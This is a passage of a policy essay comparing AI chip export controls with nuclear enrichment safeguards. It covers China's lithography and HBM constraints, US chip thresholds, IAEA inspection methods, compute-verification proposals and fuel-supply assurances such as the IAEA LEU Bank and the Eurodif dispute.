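In a separate project, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source for EUV machines in October 2026. Its output was 15 watts, and it was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. A dimmer source has to expose each wafer for longer, and a fab that prints too few wafers an hour can't earn back the cost of its machines.

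Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China's announcements of progress were partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Another professor pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both explanations fit a start-up that publicises a component and needs investors, but they fit the Shenzhen project less well, because its managers gave recruits false names to keep it secret.

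### What does the chokepoint still hold?

Chinese phone buyers can get a good phone, but Chinese AI companies cannot get nearly enough computing power from domestic chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. The longer report from Epoch AI, for which they wrote this summary, breaks down the difference:

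| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest chips | 113 million | 224 million |

An H100 equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia produces about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and Nvidia's are several times as powerful on average. The difference in real use is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia.

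Lithography controls limit China's production of AI chips, but the tightest limit in 2026 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators have Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output of computing power would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

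Consumer demand also partly weakens the chokepoint in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About half of Huawei's accelerators this year are a version of the 950 that, in Epoch AI's judgement, probably uses memory close to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones and laptops. CXMT already makes LPDDR in quantity. It moves data much more slowly than HBM, so Huawei sells this version for processing users' prompts, the stage of running a model that needs less memory traffic. CXMT is also converting some of its ordinary memory production to HBM, which uses similar chips. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, plans to use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and could reach 100,000 in 2028.

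Memory should therefore become less of a constraint, but Chinese processors will fall further behind. SMIC's next process will be only about 20 per cent denser than its current one, while TSMC moves to finer processes and Nvidia begins stacking its own logic in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. This is far more than today, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

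Satellite images provide a partial check on these estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They measured and counted the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has about 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

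The range is wide because nobody outside Huawei can see the chips, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Most of the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, many of which contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the site's capacity overstates what China could build from domestic parts alone. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a fourth building should open in late December 2026 and bring the site to 104,000 H100 equivalents. A fifth, which will use the newer 950, should follow in early 2028 and bring it to 141,000.

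Chinese companies may still have enough computing power for dangerous or military uses. They also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rent abroad, and many military applications need far less computing power than a frontier AI model does. The chokepoint limits how many large models China can train and how many people can use them.

### Did controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

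Critics say the controls created the industry they were supposed to hold back. This is hard to dispute for Huawei's phones, because Huawei bought its best processors from TSMC until 2020 and would surely have continued if it could. Chu, who writes for the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who say American controls prompted Huawei to rebuild its phone business around domestic technology. Gradient Flow extends the argument to the whole country and suggests China could get around the controls entirely within five years.

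Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chipmaking machines anyway, since its first chip fund and its self-sufficiency target came before the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects Chinese central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy stays weak. If that is right, lifting the controls would give China better machines without persuading it to stop building its own.

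The two sides are often measuring different things. Self-sufficiency is the share of a country's chips that it makes itself. A government that blocks imports raises this share automatically, even if domestic factories produce no more than before, so China can become more self-sufficient while having less computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in computing power, since they are about AI and not chips as such. By that test they look effective. Feith, in a 2026 statement for the Hudson Institute, says that China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the Chinese shortage will get worse because demand is growing so fast. But a government whose main aim was to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers would have to count the loss of Huawei's orders against the controls.

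Three people inside the Chinese effort told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Theirs is the best testimony on the short-term effect, as they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of US policy.

The timing of the EUV project is weaker evidence than either side suggests. Reuters traces the project to a government initiative about six years old, and the recruitment of foreign-based engineers to 2019. The October 2022 controls cannot have caused either, but earlier American pressure might have, since the United States had begun to press the Dutch over EUV in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

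Naura's sales followed a similar pattern. By its accounts, they grew by about 20 per cent in 2019, 50 per cent in 2020, 60 per cent in 2021, 50 per cent in each of the next two years and 35 per cent in 2024. Growth did not jump after the broad controls of October 2022, which counts against the idea that they transformed the market for Chinese tools. However, growth of 50 per cent is harder to sustain as a company gets larger, so the controls may have prevented a slowdown. The jump in 2020 fits the earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC, though the pandemic also set off a worldwide boom in chip investment that year.

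Comparing types of equipment would give better evidence. If Chinese suppliers gained ground much faster in tools that foreign companies may not sell to China than in similar tools that they may, that would point to the controls, while equal gains in both would point to Chinese policy. The tools compared would have to be similarly hard to make, because difficulty matters a great deal. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) contrasts strong Chinese sales in etching and deposition with lithography, where output is stuck at five machines a year. China has also come to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable Western embargo, which shows that state support can be enough, but neither industry has a machine as hard to copy as ASML's.

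Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, which suggests that American export controls account for part of the demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington has approved. To the extent that it succeeds, Huawei would keep those customers even without the controls.

Most likely, China would have built a large chip industry anyway, and the export controls brought that industry its best customers sooner than they would have come by choice. The controls have also kept China short of AI computing power. Whether this was a good tradeoff depends on how much the next few years of AI matter compared with the 2030s, and people disagree about this more than about the chips.

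### Why is there less commercial pressure on enrichment?

The enrichment market is tiny compared with the chip market. The world's reactors need roughly 50 million SWU a year, which would cost about $5 billion at the average 2024 contract price. Chip companies sold about $790 billion of chips in 2025. ASML's sales to China alone in 2024 were about twice the cost of all the enrichment the world needed that year.

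| | Enrichment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | About $5 billion at 2024 contract prices | About $790 billion in 2025 |
| Final users | About 440 power reactors in some 31 countries | Buyers of more than a billion phones a year, besides computers, cars and servers |
| Main suppliers at the chokepoint | Four enrichment companies, in Russia, China and western Europe | ASML for EUV; ASML and, far behind it, Nikon for immersion DUV |
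| What those suppliers sell | Enriched uranium | The machines themselves |

The number of final users affects how much political opposition a restriction meets. If a government restricts enrichment, a few electricity companies complain. If it restricts chips, it affects the sales of phone makers, carmakers and cloud companies in dozens of countries, and many of these companies have offices in the capital. But only about half a dozen companies use EUV, the most sensitive type of machine, in production or plan to, which is fewer than the number of countries that buy enrichment. With so few customers, ASML knows where every machine is, which helps governments control EUV. Immersion DUV has many more buyers and a second-hand market, and it has been much harder to restrict.

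What suppliers sell probably matters more than the size of either market. Urenco, Russia's Rosatom and the French company Orano earn their money from enriched uranium, not from centrifuges. Urenco and Orano jointly own a centrifuge maker that supplies them. If they refuse to sell a plant to a new country, they lose no regular business and may gain a fuel customer for decades. The German offer to Brazil in 1975 was different because Kraftwerk Union's main aim was to win the reactor order. ASML doesn't make chips, so it can't sell those instead of its machines. It loses revenue on every machine it is barred from selling, unless another customer wants it. TSMC's position is closer to Urenco's, because it sells chips and protects the process for making them. No government has had to persuade it not to sell that process to SMIC.

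## Can rules or inspectors separate civilian from sensitive production?

International inspectors visit enrichment plants to check that the uranium matches what the owner has declared, but nobody does this kind of check at chip fabs. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from a buyer has to write export rules that restrict sales based on how the chips are made, what they can do or who is buying them. Companies then design products to comply with those rules.

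### How inspectors check an enrichment plant

An operator could cheat at an enrichment plant by removing declared uranium, by secretly running extra uranium through the machines, or by enriching above the declared level. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, describes how inspectors look for each.

A state with a full safeguards agreement must send the International Atomic Energy Agency a preliminary design for an enrichment plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors can visit the site before construction starts, and they later walk through the plant with the drawings, looking for features the drawings leave out. They repeat these visits throughout the plant's life because an operator could change the pipework at any time.

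The second check is bookkeeping. The uranium in the plant at the start of a period, plus deliveries and minus shipments, should equal the uranium there at the end. Inspectors do this sum once for all the uranium and again for uranium-235 alone. Suppose a plant takes in 10,219 kilograms of natural uranium and ships 1,000 kilograms enriched to 4.5 per cent. It should have 9,219 kilograms of tails left. If the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the second sum also balances, because 72.7 kilograms of uranium-235 went in, 45 went out in the enriched uranium and 27.7 remain in the tails.

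Real measurements never balance exactly, and in a large plant a small percentage error can hide a lot of uranium. A plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year can make about 645 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, which contains about 29 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about 0.25 per cent of that output. Inspectors therefore also study the differences over several years, since repeated differences in the same direction suggest a faulty scale or a theft.

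Inspectors weigh only some of the cylinders. The operator has to make all deliveries and shipments available, and the inspectors aim to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. If each cylinder has a one-in-five chance of selection, they would pick at least one of ten falsified cylinders about 89 per cent of the time. Some operators report each cylinder to an electronic "mailbox", where they cannot retract the entry, and then keep the cylinder in place for an agreed time in case the inspectors choose it.

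These accounts cannot reveal unrecorded uranium. If an operator secretly feeds in extra uranium and takes out extra fuel, both sums still balance. Inspectors therefore visit the centrifuge halls unannounced to look for new valves and connections. The operator may screen off secret equipment but must leave the relevant pipes visible. Inspectors measure the gas's enrichment through the pipe walls. Since 1996 they have also wiped surfaces for particles, which can show that somebody has enriched uranium above the declared level. Cameras can record the stations where workers connect cylinders, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.

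How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for its compounds, including the gas in an enrichment plant, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested the other facilities it needs. The agency's traditional goal was to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

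A month is longer than the agency's estimate of one to three weeks. Yet *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from Sokolski's research group, NPEC, quotes guidance that detection times should roughly match conversion times. The guidance allows longer gaps where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, adds that the agency lacks the resources to meet the goals everywhere and is moving towards judging the risk in each state as a whole.

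### Can detection come too late?

In a 1970s essay reprinted in Sokolski's 2010 book, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that other governments must learn of a state's approach to a bomb while they can still act, so catching a violation was not enough by itself. He worried less about stolen material than about states that pile up plutonium or highly enriched uranium legally, in full view of inspectors. Such a state could decide to build a bomb later, even if it had not wanted one at the start. Better inspection would not solve this, so he wanted governments to rule out activities that give too little warning.

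Sokolski applies the argument to centrifuges. He estimates that a small commercial plant could produce a bomb's worth of uranium in as little as 18 hours if it starts with slightly enriched uranium, or 12 days if it starts with natural uranium. He also found that IAEA cameras had failed for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions in six years, and that inspectors learned of this only when they collected the recordings every 90 days. He thinks the IAEA should admit that it can monitor such plants but not safeguard them. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, still makes the same criticism of the agency's detection goals.

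*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) examines a less idealised case, a plant of 4 million SWU a year divided into eight units of ten cascades each. The operator reconnects one unit so that nine of its cascades enrich uranium from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent and the tenth takes it to 94 per cent. The other seven units keep making 5 per cent uranium to feed the reconnected unit. This plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month, or 17 with ten days' output of 5 per cent uranium in store. Cascades built for reactor fuel work inefficiently at higher enrichment levels, so production is about half as fast as a simple calculation would predict. The operator would also need time to change the pipes.

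On these figures, a one-year goal for low-enriched uranium makes little sense in a country with a large enrichment plant. In practice, the agency's inspectors usually visit such plants every month, make random visits several times a year, or both. But even with monthly visits, an operator could make enough material for several bombs before the next inspection.

A Belfer Center paper defending safeguards accepts that timely detection at centrifuge plants will always be very difficult and may be impossible. It argues that inspectors prevent diversion only by deterring it, because a government that expects to be caught and punished may decide not to try. Inspection also reassures neighbouring states, which might otherwise start their own programmes. The paper notes that North Korea is the only state to have broken the NPT and gone on to acquire nuclear weapons, and that inspectors discovered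 its false declaration almost as soon as they started work there.

Roberts finds little evidence that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time. Inspections may still deter governments, since successful deterrence would leave no diversion to find. Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead of misusing declared, inspected ones, which suggests that inspection discourages cheating at declared plants. It also means that effective inspection there may push cheating to secret sites.

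Better instruments could shorten the delay. Goldston and colleagues describe a monitor that clamps to a pipe and measures enrichment continuously. The IAEA introduced one in Iran in January 2016 to check compliance with the nuclear deal. Scales under the cylinders could also report the cylinders' weight continuously. An operator might defeat both instruments by announcing that a unit is closed for maintenance, so Goldston and colleagues also suggest sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes from a cut pipe. Such a system would need an extremely low rate of false alarms, or governments would learn to ignore it.

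If an alarm came within hours, other governments would have perhaps a few weeks before the state had a finished weapon. They could use that time only if they had already thought about what to do and if the state had not shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants, as Iran has since June 2025.

### Where do chip rules draw the line?

American rules rely on several measurements, which officials have added as companies found ways around the earlier ones.

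| What the rule looks at | Limit | Main changes by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process generation | Logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors | In use since October 2022 to restrict equipment and help for Chinese fabs |
| Chip performance | Score of 4,800 | Since January 2026, case-by-case review of sales to China below 21,000 |
| Performance density | 5.92 per square millimetre, for data-centre chips scoring at least 1,600 | Replaced a limit on the speed of links between chips in October 2023 |
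| Memory | HBM above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | Added in December 2024; the January 2026 review also requires a chip's total to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Transistor count | 30 billion in the packaged chip | Added in January 2025; due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 for chips without HBM |
| Named buyers | Companies on the Entity List | Extension to their affiliates suspended until 10 January 2027 |
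| Worldwide licensing | AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025 and never enforced |

Officials calculate a chip's performance score by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 accelerator can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores 15,832. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

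The density limit stops designers from cutting an accelerator into legal pieces. If Nvidia split the H100's processor into four, each piece would score 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. Nvidia would have to split it into ten to bring each piece below 1,600.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. It scores about 2,370, with a density of 2.9, just below a lower set of limits that covers weaker data-centre chips. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, and fast memory matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its users. American officials had measured how fast the chip could calculate and overlooked the memory speed that made it useful. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. Four months later they approved the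 sale of the H20.

The January 2026 change went much further, making the H200 eligible for case-by-case review even though its score is more than three times the original limit. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not qualify. American policy had moved from refusing China any strong accelerator to keeping the country roughly a generation behind.

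The transistor limit addresses the problem that a contract chipmaker prints the pattern it receives and may not know how the customer will use the chips. For example, processor dies that TSMC made for another Chinese customer turned up in Huawei's accelerators. Under the 2025 rule, the chipmaker must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted accelerator, with some exceptions. One exception covers chips from trusted designers. Another covers packaged chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the chipmaker or an approved packaging company confirms the count.

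The transistor count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the chip's area by the normal density of the process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's older accelerators, would have about 60 billion, twice the limit.

### A phone chip, a gaming card and an accelerator

Three products show how well these measurements work: Nvidia's H100, its RTX 4090 gaming card, and the XRING O1, a phone processor that the Chinese company Xiaomi designed and TSMC made.

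| | XRING O1 | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Phone | Gaming | Data centre |
| Process | 3 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family |
| Area, square millimetres | 109 | 609 | 814 |
| Transistors | 19 billion | 76 billion | 80 billion |
| Performance score | About 350 | About 5,300 | About 15,800 |
| Performance density | 3.2 | 8.7 | 19.4 |
| Memory, gigabytes a second | About 77 | About 1,000 | 3,350 |
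| HBM | No | No | Yes |

The phone chip uses the finest process of the three, so a rule based on process alone would restrict the least dangerous product first. Process generation is still a sensible basis for restricting machines, because a fab that cannot make fine transistors cannot make good accelerators, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a finished chip is. The limit of 30 billion transistors works better for finished chips. Xiaomi could order a 3-nanometre phone chip from TSMC in 2025 because the design was well below that limit.

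The gaming card is harder to classify. It has nearly as many transistors as the H100 and is made on a closely related process. American rules exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if they score below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was over that limit, so Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a version that scored about 4,700. That version works almost as well for games, and for running a modest AI model on several cards in a server.

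Transistor counts can also wrongly flag civilian chips as sensitive. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. Apple can have the chip made because the company is a trusted American designer, but a similar laptop chip from a Chinese company would fail the test.

### Are memory and packaging better markers?

HBM separates the accelerator from the other two more clearly than any other feature in the table. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A memory chip from the RTX 4090 delivers about 0.5. The legal limit of 2 falls in the wide gap between them, so officials do not have to argue over products close to the limit.

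A phone maker has no reason to pay for expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the advanced packaging it needs. HBM has only three large suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, so governments can monitor its trade more easily than the trade in graphics cards.

HBM is an imperfect marker. AMD sold gaming cards with it between 2015 and 2019, and some scientific supercomputers use it. Accelerators without HBM are a bigger problem. Huawei already sells one that probably uses the type of memory found in phones, and in 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, which uses the type found in gaming cards. Both are meant for processing prompts, so HBM is a better sign of whether a chip can train large models than of whether it can run them.

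Buyers can also disguise HBM. The American limit on HBM did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described how Chinese firms had obtained HBM stacks attached to cheap logic chips with weak solder, so that they could remove the memory later.

Advanced packaging on its own is becoming a less useful sign of sensitive production. If other phone makers follow Huawei in stacking layers of logic, a packaging plant will have the same civilian justification as a fab.

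### What would an inspector at a fab be looking for?

If a country let inspectors into its fabs, they could examine the plates that carry the circuit patterns, count wafers and follow the finished dies to the packaging plant. Telling an 800-square-millimetre accelerator from a phone chip would be much easier than measuring the enrichment of a gas through a pipe wall.

Inspectors who knew what a chip plant makes still could not tell whether its chips would have civilian or military uses. A bomb is a distinct, forbidden product, so if inspectors find weapons-grade uranium at a plant that claims to make reactor fuel, they know the owner has been lying. An AI accelerator is legal, and companies sell it mostly to civilian customers. A cloud company can use it for a chatbot today and rent it unchanged to an army's contractor tomorrow. Inspectors can also learn from uranium dust what a plant did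 years earlier, while a chip normally keeps no record of its calculations.

Chip rules therefore have to depend on the buyer and the use, as the November 2026 rule partly does, but nobody can determine either by examining the product.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model for AI?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear policy to be a guide. They say AI is useful across the whole economy, while the bomb dominates the politics of nuclear technology. They also argue that nobody can withhold AI the way suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, and that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a single crude bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology,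 such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The point about degrees is the strongest. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of nuclear material because a bomb needs a rough minimum amount. There is no comparable minimum for accelerators, so any limit on them is partly arbitrary, and no one can prove officials wrong when they move it from 4,800 to 21,000. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might create a sharp threshold, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

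Horowitz and Kahn's claim about withholding chips is weaker. They contrast chips with scarce nuclear materials, but natural uranium is not especially scarce. Enrichment plants are scarce, much like leading-edge fabs, because they are hard to build and their owners do not sell them. Horowitz and Kahn also expected Chinese firms to catch up eventually and pointed to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips. More than a year later, Huawei was still far behind Nvidia, so export controls have delayed China somewhat, though they may do no more than that, as they say.

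*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the same differences and finds that many researchers reject a direct copy of the IAEA. But she argues that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing those differences precisely, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

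One of Hatz's examples, the Baruch Plan of 1946, is directly relevant to chip controls. The United States proposed that an international body own all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A study that Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's advantage, and Chinese officials already make a similar argument about export controls.

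Another study in the review uses a Cold War missile treaty to argue that inspection works better when permitted and forbidden systems are technically easy to tell apart. Governments could encourage chip designs that are good for games or phones but poor at large-scale training. The H20 shows that this is hard, because designers can weaken one feature and strengthen another.

Hatz chose works that draw lessons from a nuclear case and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a case closely. Her sample therefore leans towards writers who find the comparison worthwhile. The review shows that these writers use the comparison in several ways, which fairly answers critics who attack only the idea of an "IAEA for AI", but it cannot show that policies based on the comparison would work.

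### Could governments verify computing instead?

Some researchers propose inspecting data centres instead of fabs. States would declare their large computing facilities, and inspectors would check that the chips were there and that nobody was using them for forbidden work. In a 2023 study that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker argued that verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

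The first half of the task might be easier than at an enrichment plant. The IAEA distinguishes between loose material, such as gas, and separate items, such as fuel rods. Accelerators are items, so an inspector can count them and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. The total should match exactly, because there are no weighing errors to hide a theft. Chips that buyers smuggled or bought before the agreement would be the main gap.

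Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Researchers also propose recording a sample of a data centre's work and repeating it on a trusted computer to see whether the owner described it truthfully. If several methods were used together, a cheat would need to defeat them all, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

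The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a full treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That limit is so low that it would cover many universities and ordinary companies. A higher limit would be less intrusive but would make it easier to hide AI training, particularly as developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips.

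Another article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that governments need not wait for new devices, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. This is technically simple but politically difficult, since each side would fear exposing its secrets. Enrichment companies had the same fear, and the IAEA addressed it with agreed inspection routes and screens. An AI company's model is harder to screen off, because auditors may need to examine the secret itself.

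Wohlstetter's objection would also apply to these facilities. A state could build an enormous declared data centre, obey the rules for years and then expel the inspectors. It would not have to reconnect any pipes before starting the forbidden work, but the work would still take time. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to do 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. Other governments could respond during that month if they knew about the training. Once it was over they would have much less to target, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in minutes.

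## Can guaranteed supply persuade states to do without their own capacity?

Inspectors and export rules cannot fully separate civilian from sensitive production, so suppliers have also offered assured supply, a guarantee of fuel or chips, to states that might otherwise build their own plants. Goodman describes the nuclear version, in which a state with reliable deliveries, backed by a formal arrangement, can avoid the cost and technical difficulty of enriching uranium. American officials have used similar reasoning to defend selling China accelerators that are good but not the best.

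Suppliers also treat an offer of guaranteed fuel as a test of motive. A state that wants only fuel, and can buy it on good terms, has less reason to build an enrichment plant. If it refuses the fuel, other governments may conclude that it wanted something else. But a state may also refuse because it doubts the supplier's promise. Goodman writes that when George W. Bush offered fuel in 2004 to states that gave up enrichment, some suspected he was trying to take away their rights.

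### Reserves of last resort

The IAEA owns a stock of low-enriched uranium, called the LEU Bank, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Donors gave $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years of operation, according to the news agency NucNet. They include the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American group.

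Russia keeps a second stock at Angarsk in Siberia, under IAEA control. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010) describes it as open to any IAEA member that meets its non-proliferation obligations but cannot buy fuel for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial.

| | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | December 2019 | February 2011 |
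| Size | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Who paid | Donors | Russia, for uranium worth about $250 million in 2010 |
| Price to a buyer | Full cost of restocking | Market spot price |

The IAEA sets strict conditions for buying from the bank. Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the supply to one of the state's power plants, and the state must be unable to get the uranium anywhere else. The state must have a full safeguards agreement. The agency's latest report must have found no diversion of the state's declared material, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards problem in that state. The buyer may use the uranium only for power reactor fuel, and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further or pass it on.

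The Kazakh plant says nobody has asked for uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. NTI reported that no state had signed up for the Russian reserve by March 2010, and the IAEA's later account, *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, mentions no withdrawals. That could simply mean the ordinary market works. It is hard to find a government that gave up enrichment because of either reserve. The United Arab Emirates made its promise to forgo enrichment in 2009, before either reserve existed.

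The IAEA estimates that the bank's 90 tonnes would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. South Korea's reactors need roughly 400 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so the bank would last them less than three months. It suits countries with one or two reactors, which have the weakest commercial reason to enrich. The American Interest's *Containing the Nuclear Red Zone Threat* (2006) calculated that a national plant would be economically attractive only to a state with at least ten large reactors. For a smaller programme, the only serious civilian reason left to enrich is security of supply, which a reserve can address.

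The IAEA's fuel bank does not protect every state against a political cutoff. Governments in a safeguards dispute have the most reason to fear one, but the IAEA's conditions exclude them from the bank. Iran, for example, could not draw on it today.

The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a factory must turn into fuel rods of the right design. Many Russian-built reactors still get their rods from Russia. Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry* lists Armenia, Belarus, China, Hungary, India and Iran as countries that have kept their Russian fuel contracts for the VVER, a common type of these reactors. Uranium from the bank in Kazakhstan would not help them much if Russia stopped making the rods. Ukraine escaped this dependence by approving fuel from the American company Westinghouse after years of testing.

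Fuel leasing would cover more of the fuel chain than a fuel bank does. The supplier delivers finished fuel and takes it back after use, so the customer never accumulates plutonium. Russia does this at Bushehr. Leasing would also relieve South Korea's crowded storage pools, which a fuel bank cannot do. But the supplier has to accept other countries' radioactive waste, and voters in most countries object to that.

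### What happened between Iran and Eurodif?

Iranian officials cite Eurodif, the enrichment company in France, as proof that foreign supply is unreliable. The history in the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* only partly supports that claim.

Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain were partners in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company founded in 1973. The plant was to be in France, and the other partners would help pay for it and buy its enriched uranium. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, which entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

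Iran itself cancelled the agreement after the 1979 revolution, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. It stopped its payments and demanded its loan back. France replied that Iran owed money for enrichment it had ordered and then cancelled. The French side sued for damages and sought to freeze the loan repayments, in litigation reported as *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021). The two governments settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest.

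By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver, although Iran still owned part of Eurodif. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reports that Iran owned 40 per cent of a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. Iran's indirect share was therefore 10 per cent.

Iran caused the first break, and France could make a reasonable contractual case for the second. The 1991 refusal shut nothing down, because Iran had no working power reactor then. But the episode shows that part-ownership is a poor guarantee of supply. Iran's shares gave it no control over a plant on French soil under French law, and a dispute over its money lasted more than a decade. An Iranian planner with no interest in weapons could have concluded that the country should make its own fuel.

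### Jointly owned plants

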